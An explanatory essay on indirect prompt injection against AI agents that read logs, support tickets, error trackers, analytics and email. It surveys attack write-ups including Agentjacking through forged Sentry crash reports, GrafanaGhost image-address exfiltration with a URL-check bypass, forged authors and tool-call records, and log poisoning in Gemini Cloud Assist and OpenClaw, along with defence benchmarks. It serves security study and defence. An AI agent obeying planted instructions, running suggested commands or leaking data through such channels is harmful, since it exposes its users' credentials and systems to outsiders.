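# Security assumptions that fail when an AI agent reads logs, tickets, analytics and email

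## Data stores built for human readers

Most organisations keep records that outsiders can write to. A customer fills in a support form, a stranger sends an email, and a visitor's browser identifies itself in a line of text that the web server copies into a log. A data store is a place where an organisation keeps records for later reading, such as a log, ticket queue, mailbox or file share. It is an outsider-writable store if someone outside the organisation can put text into it. For a long time, the people who set up such stores could expect that staff would read the text and judge it, or that nobody would read it. That expectation is a reader assumption, a usually unwritten belief about who or what will read a data store and what that reader will do with it.

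AI agents, a new kind of reader, are language models that can call tools to run commands, query databases or send messages. Companies connect them to ticket queues, mailboxes and logs, often with the same access as the staff they work for. If an outsider writes a request into one of these stores, the agent may use that access to carry it out. A security review that looked only at the store would find nothing new, because the store itself has not changed.

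### How an agent comes to read a store

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that agents run. The agent keeps a context, which is all the text the model receives for the current task. The context starts with only the system prompt, in which the developer describes the tools and sets rules for using them. The user's request comes next. The software around the model then sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

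Text from a data store comes in with the tool results. The user doesn't paste it in and often never sees it.

Search is the oldest way for stored text to reach an agent. The agent runs a query over the company's documents or the web, and the best matches go into its context, whoever wrote them. A newer way is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lists MCP among the frameworks that make it straightforward to connect a model to local tools and remote services. An MCP server is a small program that offers a system's functions in the standard's format. Once a ticket system has one, any compatible agent with a login can read the tickets.

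A software update can also give an AI agent access to a data store, when the vendor of a mail program or browser builds in an assistant. The person responsible for the store may never have decided to let an agent read it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of an early example, the sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open. Text on the page that the user could not see still changed what the model did.

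### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Emails, web pages, documents and the user's own request deserve very different amounts of trust. The software still joins them into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments a language model works on, and the same network layers process all of it, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains. Markers in the sequence show where a tool result starts and stops, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But the markers are also text, and the training only makes the model more likely to favor the user's words. No separate component keeps a sentence in an email from influencing the model's next action.

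The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made this the main point of a warning to security staff in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote that there is no "data" and no "instructions" inside a model, only the next token to predict.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in data that an agent later reads and treats as if its user had given them. Greshake and colleagues introduced the concept in 2023, when most work on attacking language models still assumed the attacker was the person typing. They showed that an attacker could instead plant the text in a web page, an email or a code repository that a model would read. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it.

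Choi and colleagues put the definition into a formula. Let I stand for the genuine instructions, T for data that outsiders cannot alter (the sender's address on an email, as the mail server recorded it), U for data that they can alter (the body of the email), and A for the attacker's text. A plus sign means that one text sits inside another. The attack succeeds when

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

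The attacker could write only in the body of an email, but the model's output is nearly the same as if the attacker had written in the instructions.

The formula also shows that a command in outside data is not an attack by itself. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states that the embedded command is necessary but not sufficient, because the agent must also treat an unauthenticated source as authoritative. This distinction matters in a support queue, where almost every ticket asks for something. "Please cancel my order" is a command from an outsider, and acting on it may be the support agent's job. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* that permission to publish content does not include the authority to direct the agent that reads it.

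### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this kind of failure a confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name and described a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

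Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, and the staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save these statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the company lost its billing information.

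Hardy finds no faulty line of code. The routine that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmer wrote it, but became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its customer and its home directory, and couldn't specify which one it was using for a given file. An agent that works through a ticket queue is in much the same position. It has a staff member's access and reads text written by strangers, and an ordinary tool call doesn't record whose instructions led to it.

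A four-step example, adapted from Park, in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, shows how the pieces fit:

1. An outsider submits a support ticket through a company's public form. Besides a complaint, the ticket contains sentences asking its handler to copy certain records into the ticket's comments.
2. The support system saves the ticket in its database. The firewall in front of the form lets it through, since it is ordinary prose with no code in it.
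3. A staff member asks an agent to sort the new tickets. The agent fetches them through MCP, and their text joins the staff member's request in the context.
4. The model takes the outsider's sentences as part of the job. It uses its database tool to read the company's authentication tokens, strings that let whoever holds them log in, and posts them in a comment thread that the outsider can see.

In the fourth step, the agent acts only under its own account and through tools the company approved, so the audit log shows routine work. Park points out that without the agent, the ticket would sit in the database and do nothing. Park works for Trend Micro, a security company that sells products to defend against such attacks, and a handful of demonstrations is not enough to support the article's claim that most agents of this kind are exposed. Whether or not that claim is true, the attack requires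 only an agent that reads outsiders' text, has access the outsiders lack, and sometimes fails to tell their wishes from its user's.

### Older cases of text that found a new reader

Software has made harmless text dangerous before, by giving it a reader that the people who collected it did not expect. All four cases below involve logs.

In stored cross-site scripting, the supposedly inert text is a forum comment or a log message, and the new reader is a web browser. Browsers run scripts they find in a page, so a script in a stored comment runs on the machine of whoever opens it, with access to that person's session. MITRE's *CWE-79*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of an administrator viewing logs. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a 2023 flaw of this kind in the log viewer of the server tool Webmin.

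Spreadsheets did the same for exported tables. Staff export names or ticket summaries to a file and open it in a spreadsheet program. *CSV Injection*, a page by the software security non-profit OWASP, explains that the program treats any cell beginning with an equals sign as a formula, which can send the sheet's contents elsewhere. GCVE listed this flaw in Snipe-IT as recently as August 2026. Snipe-IT stored the browser's description of itself in an activity log and later exported it unaltered for an administrator to open.

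Log poisoning through file inclusion requires two flaws. A web server logs text that visitors supply, such as the username in a failed login, and a faulty page on the same site lets a visitor choose a file for the site to load. PentesterLab's *Log Poisoning* describes how an attacker puts code into the log and then makes the site load the log as part of a page. The interpreter for the site's programming language then runs the code.

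Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a logging library that a vast number of Java programs use. Log4j searched each log message for a special lookup notation, and one type of lookup made it fetch code from an address in the message and run it. Programmers had assumed that the library would just write the message to a file as text. Because the logger itself interpreted the message, the code ran before anyone opened the log.

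Security protocols often fail when circumstances change and nobody revisits the assumptions behind them. For example, the engineers who set the standards for magnetic stripes on bank cards in the early 1980s assumed that the data on the stripe was not secret, and that only trustworthy equipment, such as a cash machine or a bank clerk's terminal, would handle the card. Both assumptions were reasonable at the time. Then banks added security codes to the stripe because of forgery, and shops began to take cards at their own tills, but the stripe data still travelled unencrypted. In 1993, money disappeared from accounts across the Netherlands after an employee of a filling station near Utrecht tapped the line from the card reader and watched customers type their PINs.

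The change came from many separate decisions over years, none of which looked like a decision to expose card data. Tymshare's extra permission for its compiler was also a small convenience. The manager who switches on an assistant for the support desk is probably thinking about response times, and the person who designed the public ticket form may have left the company long ago.

### Where the parallel stops

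Programmers can write down remedies for the older flaws because the program reading the data follows an exact grammar. A spreadsheet program treats a cell as a formula only if it begins in certain ways, and OWASP lists six characters to watch for. OWASP also calls the attack difficult to mitigate, since an attacker can use commas and quotation marks to start a new cell, but the rules for handling those are also short.

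The usual remedy is escaping, which means rewriting special characters so that the program reading them displays them rather than executing them. MITRE gives the example of someone typing a heart, "<3", into a chat. A filter that deletes the less-than sign leaves only the 3, while encoding the sign keeps the heart on the screen and prevents a browser from treating it as the start of a script. The Log4j maintainers instead removed the lookups from log messages altogether.

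Databases have an even cleaner solution. In SQL injection, text from a web form reaches a database as part of a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so the database engine can never interpret a value as a command. David C credits such better defaults with making SQL injection rare, though only after about a decade of breaches, and sees no equivalent for language models. He would call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy can be properly fixed, as Tymshare's compiler eventually could be, but anyone designing a system around a language model has to plan for some remaining confusion.

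Commands written in natural language contain no special characters to escape. A request to send records to a stranger uses the same letters and punctuation as a complaint about missing records. A filter can look for phrases from known attacks, but attackers can rephrase them in endless ways. Even a perfect detector of commands would help little in a queue full of legitimate requests. According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, a detector that looks only at content cannot tell good requests from bad ones, because the difference is whether the resulting action serves a purpose that someone with authority approved.

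Even when data has a grammar, models do not follow it exactly. Choi and colleagues tested this with an attack that contains no instructions. The attacker writes an email whose body contains what looks like the end of that email and the start of another from a trusted colleague. In terms of the formula above, the model reads A as part of T, the data that outsiders supposedly cannot alter. An ordinary parser would read the email correctly, because the mail tool escapes the quotation marks in the body to mark them as plain text.

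The team tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 questions about structured records such as emails, calendar entries and code comments. On records in JSON, a common notation that sets off values with quotation marks and braces, the models returned the forged value in 31% to 43% of attacks, even though the attacker's quotation marks were escaped. On GPT-5.2, the attack worked almost as often with dollar signs in place of quotation marks (39%) as with escaped quotation marks (42%).

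Removing every character that resembled a quotation mark or bracket cut the attack success rate on JSON to 3% or less. It also lowered the models' accuracy on harmless records from 81–85% to 68–72%, since web addresses and file paths need some of those characters. Adding an unguessable tag to each field name worked better, but free text has no fields to tag. The models tested were from late 2025, and newer ones may well read structure more carefully. Escaping is enough to protect a parser, but it left these models open to attack in about a third of cases or more.

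Newer models are much better at resisting injected instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through chat, but on an average of 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed.

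In one respect, then, agents are harder targets than the old software, because a good model resists nearly every time, while an unpatched spreadsheet export fails every time. But attackers can usually write to an outsider-writable store for free, and they can vary the wording. If each attempt had a 3.77% chance of success and attempts were independent, twenty of them would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one phrasing will often resist similar ones, so this calculation shows only that a low rate per attempt can add up. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, June 2026) quotes OWASP's Ariel Fogel calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

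### The reader assumptions

Filtering or escaping specific characters won't make a ticket safe for an agent, so an organisation has to know which of its data stores relied on a human reader, and for what. Five assumptions are common.

| Reader assumption | Where it is common | Why it was reasonable | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person will judge reports from anyone | Error trackers, analytics | A developer notices an odd report and ignores it | The agent may follow directions in a fake report, such as one sent to the error tracker Sentry |
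| Recorded hostile text is inert | Security and system logs | Analysts need the attacker's exact words as evidence | The attacker's words enter the context of the agent that investigates the attack |
| Staff use their privileges deliberately | Support tickets, web forms, work items | An employee knows which requests come from customers | A stranger's text can set off actions under a staff member's access |
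| An unread message does nothing | Email archives | A message that nobody opens persuades nobody | A search can bring the message into the context months later |
| What is hard to find is safe | File shares | Few people dig through old folders | The agent can search everything its user has permission to open |

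## Error trackers and analytics that accept reports from anyone

A web page usually crashes on the visitor's machine, where its developers can't see what went wrong. Many companies therefore add code to their pages that reports each crash to an error tracker, a service such as Sentry that groups similar reports into issues for developers to fix. Analytics services work in much the same way, except that the page reports visits, clicks and purchases.

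The visitor has no account with the error tracker, so the page has to include a credential. Anyone who loads the page can find this credential in the source code, and hiding it would not help, because the browser has to use it. Engineers dealt with this by making the credential a public write key, which lets anyone who holds it add records to a data store but not read existing ones.

Sentry's public write key is the Data Source Name (DSN), a web address that contains a public key, a server name and a customer's project number. Sentry's documentation page *Data Source Name (DSN)* describes DSNs as safe to publish because they give no access to stored data. Sentry acknowledges that anyone can use a DSN to send an organisation events "with any information they want", but calls this "a rare occurrence". If this causes trouble, the customer can block the sender's network address, or revoke the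 key and issue a new one.

### What a false report used to cost

Answers on Sentry's user forum show that its design assumed unwanted events would do little harm. In the thread *DSN private/public*, a customer asks whether to keep the DSN out of the company's code. The reply is that the DSN is not secret, that the worst anyone could do with it is send events to the account, and that all analytics services have this problem. In *Getting server errors from a server I don't own*, a customer who has received errors from an unfamiliar web address is told to replace the key and see whether the "noisy data" stops.

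Sentry also lets customers accept reports only from websites on a list. It checks the Origin header, which the browser sets to the site that a request comes from. A script running outside a browser can set that header to any site, as a customer points out in *Client-side logging and security*. The reply was, "There's not realistically anything we can do to prevent that." Any key inside an app on a user's device carries the same risk.

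Accepting reports from anyone was reasonable while developers were the ones reading them. A fake crash report might waste a few minutes of a developer's time, and a large number of them might hide the real ones for an afternoon. But blocking an address or replacing a key only helps after somebody has noticed a fake report, and an agent may act on the first one it reads before anyone has looked at it.

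### How Agentjacking works

In June 2026, the security company Tenet Security showed that a fake crash report could make a coding agent run a stranger's program. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls the attack Agentjacking. It has five steps:

1. The attacker finds the target's DSN in the JavaScript code of its website. Censys, a search engine for systems connected to the internet, can help to find DSNs in bulk.
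2. The attacker uses the DSN to send Sentry an error that never happened. Sentry asks for no other credential. The attacker chooses the error message, the tags and even the stack trace, which is the list of functions that were supposedly running at the time of the crash.
3. The attacker makes part of the report look like official advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that the error message and the names of some data fields contain Markdown, a simple notation for headings and blocks of code. The fake report includes a section titled "Resolution", which recommends a command. By the time Sentry's MCP server has passed it on, the section looks just like Sentry's own guidance.
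4. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved issues in Sentry. The agent fetches them through the MCP server, and the fake report arrives with the real ones.
5. The agent runs the recommended command on the developer's machine. In Tenet's test, the command downloaded a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, and ran it with the developer's own permissions.

Tenet's package only checked which data it could access. On a typical developer's machine, that can include keys to cloud services, access tokens for GitHub and the addresses of private code repositories. A malicious package could send all of these to an attacker.

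Each component in this chain worked as intended. Sentry accepted a report from a stranger, which a DSN is meant to allow. Its MCP server fetched the report but could not run commands. The agent could run commands because developers use it to build and test software. A reviewer who assessed each component separately could reasonably have approved them all.

Agentjacking works even on models that resist nearly all injected instructions in benchmarks. Many benchmark attacks try to pull the agent away from its task, for example by telling an agent that is summarising emails to forward them to a stranger. In Agentjacking, the developer has asked for a fix and the attacker offers one, so following the advice looks like part of the job. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that agents ran the command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. An agent that treats the "Resolution"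 section as Sentry's own advice has no reason to apply that rule to it.

### What Tenet's figures count

Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in these results. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that the company was launching with $6 million in seed funding. In the same article, Tenet's Nevo Poran argued that the only place left to catch such threats is "at runtime", when an agent decides to act. That conclusion is also an argument for buying Tenet's product. This interest is a reason to check what each number measures, though the findings could still be true.

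The largest figure is 2,388, the number of organisations for which Tenet found a working DSN that an attacker could use to inject events. It includes organisations that use Sentry on their websites as its documentation describes, whether or not they use AI agents to read error reports. The attack would have no effect on an organisation whose developers read every report themselves. According to Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*, 71 of the 2,388 have a website among the top million in a widely used ranking.

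Tenet also reports more than 100 cases in which an agent acted on the fake report. Tenet's post gives the figure as a number of agents, while Hackread's *Agentjacking* gives it as a number of organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. These cases are the best evidence of the three because they show the whole chain working at real companies. They don't show that criminals have used the method, because the code that ran was Tenet's harmless test package.

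Two sources disagree about what the 85% success rate measures. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives it as the result of controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, three widely used coding agents. Callahan describes it as the rate across more than 100 organisations. The first version would measure how often an agent obeys the fake report after reading it. For the attack to work outside a test, a company must also have connected an agent to Sentry and let it run commands, and a developer must ask it about the right issue. The hundred or so cases are about 4% of the 2,388 exposed organisations. That isn't a success rate either, since many of the others may have had no agent to attack, but it shows that far fewer organisations can be hijacked than are exposed.

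Tenet's claim that nothing catches the attack is too strong. To a firewall, the attack does look like a developer's machine downloading a package from npm, which happens all day. Tenet argues that security tools look for unauthorised behaviour and that every action here is authorised. But the company has also released free protective settings for Cursor and Claude Code. As Callahan describes them, they allow connections only to approved addresses, require a person to approve each command, and keep the agent away from folders that hold credentials. These ordinary security controls don't stop a fake report from misleading an agent, but they can stop the download or the theft that follows.

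Attackers can also reach agents through systems other than error trackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes Ghostjacking, a later Tenet attack in which a company's own agents reroute its email and web traffic around the firewall.

### Could Sentry have fixed it?

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3, 2026. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, says that Sentry's leadership acknowledged the issue the same day but declined to fix it at the root, calling it "technically not defensible". By June 12, according to Callahan, Sentry had added a filter across its whole service. Hackread, citing Tenet, reports that the filter blocked the specific text in Tenet's demonstration. An attacker could get past such a filter by using different wording.

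Much of Sentry's position is right. Sentry can't give the page a secret for signing genuine reports, since an attacker can read whatever the page contains. It has no independent record of a crash on a visitor's machine to compare with the report. It also can't reject every error message that contains a command, because genuine messages often do. For example, when a program can't find a component it needs, the error may include the command that installs it.

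These arguments apply to the reports that Sentry accepts, but Sentry has much more control over what it sends to agents, since it also provides the MCP server. The fake "Resolution" section was convincing because a stranger's text looked like Sentry's own. Sentry could send its guidance in a separate part of the response, remove headings and code blocks from text that strangers can write, and mark reports submitted with a public key.

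There is some evidence that this kind of change would help. When Choi and colleagues added random tags to field names and told the model to trust only fields with the right tag, forged values succeeded at most 3% of the time, down from about a third or more. Similar tags would make it harder to pass off a stranger's text as Sentry's advice. A stranger could still write a persuasive error message in ordinary sentences, and some agents would probably follow it.

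Customers can also separate their reports by origin. Sentry already advises them to use different DSNs for an application's browser code and its server code. The server's DSN never has to appear in a web page. The forum answer about the unfamiliar errors makes the same distinction, treating fake data as more serious when the company has never published the key. Attackers would find it harder to reach an agent that read only server errors, but they still could, because a server error often includes whatever the user typed just before the crash.

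Sentry can't guarantee that a report is genuine, but it could make a forged one much less convincing. Blocking a single string does neither. Sentry is right that part of the problem lies with the agent, because the same agent may read GitHub comments and documentation that don't come from Sentry.

### GrafanaGhost

The attacker in Agentjacking wanted to run code. An agent that can't run code may still leak what it reads, and dashboards bring together a lot of sensitive information. Companies use Grafana to monitor their servers on dashboards, and many also use it for financial figures and customer information, according to Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection*. In April 2026, Noma Security published GrafanaGhost, an attack on Grafana's AI assistant. Noma, which also sells AI security, had earlier disclosed the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's agents.

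Accounts differ on how the attacker's text reached the assistant. Particle.news' *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Lets AI Features Leak Data From Grafana* describes a request for a specially written web address, which put the instructions into a log. Web servers commonly log the address of every request, even if the page doesn't exist, so this would take no password. daily.dev reports that the instructions were on a web page the attacker controlled, and that the assistant processed them while a user did something ordinary, such as browsing logs. Both outlets summarise other reports, and they may be describing different parts of one attack.

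The attacker also needed an outbound channel, which is any way that data can leave an organisation through an agent. GrafanaGhost used an image for this. When a program loads an image from another website, it sends that site a request containing the image's address. The address can end with extra text, which the site's owner can read in the server's log. The attacker injected instructions for the assistant to show an image from the attacker's server, with company data at the end of the image's address. The data left as soon as the program tried to load the image, even if no picture appeared.

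To prevent this, Grafana blocked images from outside websites, but SecurityWeek reports a flaw in the function that checked image addresses. The attack used an address that began with two slashes and left out the usual "https:". Browsers treat such an address as pointing to another website, but a careless check may classify it as a file on the same site because it starts with a slash. The model was also supposed to reject injected instructions containing images, but Noma found a keyword that made it accept them as legitimate.

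Grafana Labs fixed the part that displays images soon after Noma reported the problem. The two companies still disagree about how serious it was. SecurityWeek quotes Noma's claim of "zero user interaction". According to daily.dev, Grafana says the attack required significant user interaction and the assistant warned users. Noma says the attack took fewer than two steps and users saw no warning.

Noma's two statements don't quite match, since "fewer than two" could mean one. Perhaps a user had to open a log or ask the assistant a question, and Noma didn't count this because staff do it all the time. The disagreement about warnings matters more. If the assistant warned the user, a person still had a chance to judge the text, as the designers of the log expected. If it gave no warning, a user could have leaked the data just by doing normal work. The repair closes the channel whether or not someone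 notices the instructions.

### Fake figures

An attacker who can write to an analytics store may not need to include any instructions. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a way to secure agents, describes attacks in which the agent carries out exactly the steps its user wanted, but with a value the attacker chose. For example, the agent might make a transfer the user requested, but send the money to the attacker's bank account.

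Public write keys make it easy to submit false values. If a shop's web page reports each purchase to an analytics service, a script can report a thousand purchases that never happened and include false information about where the buyers came from. When someone follows a link, the browser usually sends the new site a referrer, the address of the page or site that contained the link. Marketing staff use referrers to see which sites bring in customers, but the visitor's software supplies the referrer and can set it to anything.

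Suppose a shop has an agent move its advertising money each week to the sites that send the most buyers. The owner of one of those sites could report fake purchases with that site as the referrer. A human analyst might wonder why a small hobby site had suddenly overtaken a search engine, and find that all the purchases came from one network at three in the morning, or that the shop never received the money. The agent might see only the total for each site, without the times and network addresses that would have revealed the fraud. An analyst who looked only at the totals could make the same mistake, but is more likely to remember last week's figures and to know that nobody had launched a campaign.

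Agents can also be suspicious of figures. *ClawSafety* (2026) describes an attempt to mislead an agent with false data on web dashboards. The researchers began with simple pages, moved on to professional charts, then changed only a few digits, and finally added cover stories, such as an account migration, to explain the differences. All twelve versions failed. The agent had local files with different values and noticed the mismatch.

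That result depends on the agent having something to compare the data with. A shop can check purchases against its payment records, but it may have no second record of page visits or referrers. Even if a second record exists, someone has to give the agent access to it.

The attack that worked in *ClawSafety* looked more like a report in an error tracker. The most effective approach was to put a single serious alert on the relevant dashboard and leave the data everywhere else unchanged, so the agent had no conflicting figures to notice. This result comes from one series of 23 versions, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, but it suggests that an agent may check a number more carefully than a warning.

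### Agent data injection

An attacker can also forge information that outsiders aren't supposed to control, such as who wrote a comment. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. The fake email inside another email, which fooled their models despite escaped quotation marks, is one example. In the same notation as before, where T is the data that outsiders can't alter and U the data that they can, the attack succeeds when

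LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

The agent now treats the attacker's text as a trusted fact rather than an instruction, and continues the task its user gave it.

The researchers assumed that the attacker could post content where the agent would read it and knew the format in which the agent receives its data, but could not tamper with the agent or its prompts. The format is often easy to find out, because some agents show it on screen and others have public source code. When the format exists only on a vendor's servers, the researchers had to trick the model into revealing it, which doesn't always work.

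They then demonstrated three attacks on real products:

- **A false button.** Browser agents often receive a web page as a list of its elements, each with a number. The attacker writes a product review that contains what looks like another entry in the list, a "Read More" button with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. A user asks for a summary of the reviews, and the agent clicks to read more and buys the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.
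- **A false author.** A developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer suggested on GitHub. The attacker has posted a comment that appears to contain a second comment, written by the maintainer, with a command to run. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all fell for it.
- **A false review.** The attacker proposes a change to a project's code. The description imitates the record of a tool call in which the agent fetched the new code and found it harmless. The same three coding agents took this for their own earlier work and merged the real, malicious code without reading it.

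These agents asked for confirmation, but that was little help. In the case of the false author, Claude Code told the user that the package was the one "suggested by maintainer". The user might have been suspicious of a stranger's comment, but saw only the agent's mistaken account of it. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without saying which button it would click.

To measure how often such attacks work, the researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and the chat program Slack. They gave 96 ordinary tasks to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and added 108 attacks with forged data. Of these attacks, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 attacks that used ordinary injected instructions.

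The gap is large, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The injected instructions came from a benchmark that has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train their models against such attacks, whereas the researchers created the forged data for this test. Still, the result shows that a model can be very good at rejecting strangers' commands but easy to mislead about who wrote what.

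The researchers repeated the test with several defences:

| Defence | How it works | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent makes a plan before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
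| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable tag to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | A separate model with no tools reads outside data and extracts values from it | 25.0% |
| Progent | Rules limit what the agent's tools can do | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | Software also tracks which values outsiders could have influenced, and restricts their use | 0% |

Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 injected instructions but none of the 108 attacks with forged data, because those attacks contain no commands. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 through because the agent was still doing what its user had asked. It referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of them.

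Only CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of normal tasks the agent completed from 86.5% with no added defence to 36.5%. With random tags, the agent completed 83.3% of its normal tasks, but the tags failed to stop more than a quarter of the attacks.

The attacks that got past the tags mostly added an item to a list. For example, when the user asked for the total of all transactions, the agent included a fake transaction even though its tag was wrong. Fake analytics events would be even harder to exclude, because an attacker with a public write key can make the service create a real record, which the tagging software would then tag correctly.

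## Security and system logs that record hostile text word for word

Developers can assume that most reports in an error tracker are honest, but security analysts know that some log entries describe attacks, often in the attacker's own words. Security staff have therefore never trusted this text, but they have assumed that it can do no more harm once it is in the log. The Log4Shell vulnerability made that assumption false in 2021, until a patch fixed the logging library. An agent that reads logs makes it false again, and patching a library won't fix the problem this time.

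### Why logs keep the attacker's words

A web server usually logs one line for each request. The line gives the time, the sender's network address, the web address requested and the user agent, a short text in which a browser or other program identifies itself. (The term is unrelated to AI agents.) The server supplies the time, but the sender chooses the web address and the user agent and can put almost anything in them. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists several fields in other logs that outsiders can also fill, including the contents of submitted forms, the domain names that computers look up, and the usernames people try at login.

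Windows records failed logins too, so a username in the log doesn't have to belong to a real account. In an example from LevelBlue, a security company, an attacker uses the username field to tell any model that summarises the log to give a false name and network address for the computer behind the attempt. In the domain field, the attacker tells the model to hide the change from the user. An analyst who relied on the resulting summary would investigate the wrong computer.

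Logging software could delete hostile text, but analysts use it to investigate attacks. A user-agent string can reveal which scanning tool an attacker used, and a strange web address can show which flaw the attacker was looking for. A series of attempted usernames may match a stolen staff list. If the software rewrote these fields, investigators could no longer connect one attack with another or prove what had happened.

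Line breaks are the one exception to word-for-word logging, and careful software escapes them before it writes to the log. Otherwise, an attacker who can put a line break into a logged field can make the rest of the text look like a new, genuine entry. Escaping protects the boundaries between entries but doesn't change the words.

A web application firewall checks requests before they reach a site, answers those that look like attacks with an error page, and logs the refusal. The log entry records an attack that has already failed, which gave analysts a further reason not to worry, but it also puts the text of the request into the company's own records. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown describes what happens when an agent reads those records: "the firewall block that dutifully records the attempt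 becomes the delivery mechanism".

Pandey and Bhujang argue that logs differ from the web pages and documents studied in most earlier work on indirect prompt injection. An attacker who plants text on a web page has to hope that somebody's agent will visit it, whereas a log collects the attacker's text automatically. A single request can contain both an attack and an instruction telling the agent to overlook it.

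More of these logs now go to models. In October, Cloudflare (2026), which runs a network that protects websites, described a team of AI agents that analyse security alerts for its Managed Defense service. Ordinary software collects the evidence, and the agents make recommendations to human analysts. This design keeps a person between the log and any response, but the model may still read the attacker's words as part of the evidence.

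### A phishing link in Google's log assistant

*The Trifecta* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes an early case the company found in Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant for people who run services on Google's cloud. The assistant read raw log entries to summarise them. To test whether an outsider could exploit this, the researchers sent a request with instructions in its user agent to a program they had set up as a mock victim. Google's logging service saved the request as usual. The researchers then acted as the victim and asked Gemini about the entry. Its summary contained their message and a link to a phishing page, a fake page built to collect passwords.

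The injected text began with the characters that would normally end the user agent field, so the model read the rest as something other than log data. Choi and colleagues exploited the same weakness with their forged emails.

A victim was unlikely to notice the hostile text because Gemini showed only part of the log text unless the user opened a section called "Additional prompt details". The victim also didn't have to select the attacker's entry. Tenable lists general questions that could lead Gemini to look through the logs, such as why an application was failing for some users.

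Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* rates the flaw as medium severity, which seems fair for a misleading link that somebody still has to click. Tenable also argues that an attacker could have told Gemini to look up a company's cloud resources or misconfigured access permissions and put the results in a link. Gemini had access to that information, but Tenable did not demonstrate this attack.

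Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google fixed it by March 2025. Log summaries now show the full web address as plain text instead of a clickable link, which makes a phishing link easier to recognise. But the assistant has to read the user agent to explain the entry, so an attacker could still try to make the explanation wrong.

### OpenClaw's own log

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can read its owner's messages, use cloud accounts and run commands. It also keeps a log of its own operation, which owners ask it to read when something stops working. *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026), by the European security company Eye Security, reports that anyone who could reach an OpenClaw system over the internet could write to this log without a password. When a connection closed early, OpenClaw logged the sender's user agent and Origin header exactly as they arrived, with room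 for almost 14,800 characters. Eye Security estimated that more than 10,000 OpenClaw systems were reachable online.

The company then tried to exploit the flaw and mostly failed. Its researchers wrote text that imitated the end of one log record and the start of another, sent it to their own system and asked the agent to debug a problem. The agent warned them of a possible prompt injection and followed none of the instructions they had planted. Eye Security thought a determined attacker with that much room might do better, but it didn't claim to have taken over an agent.

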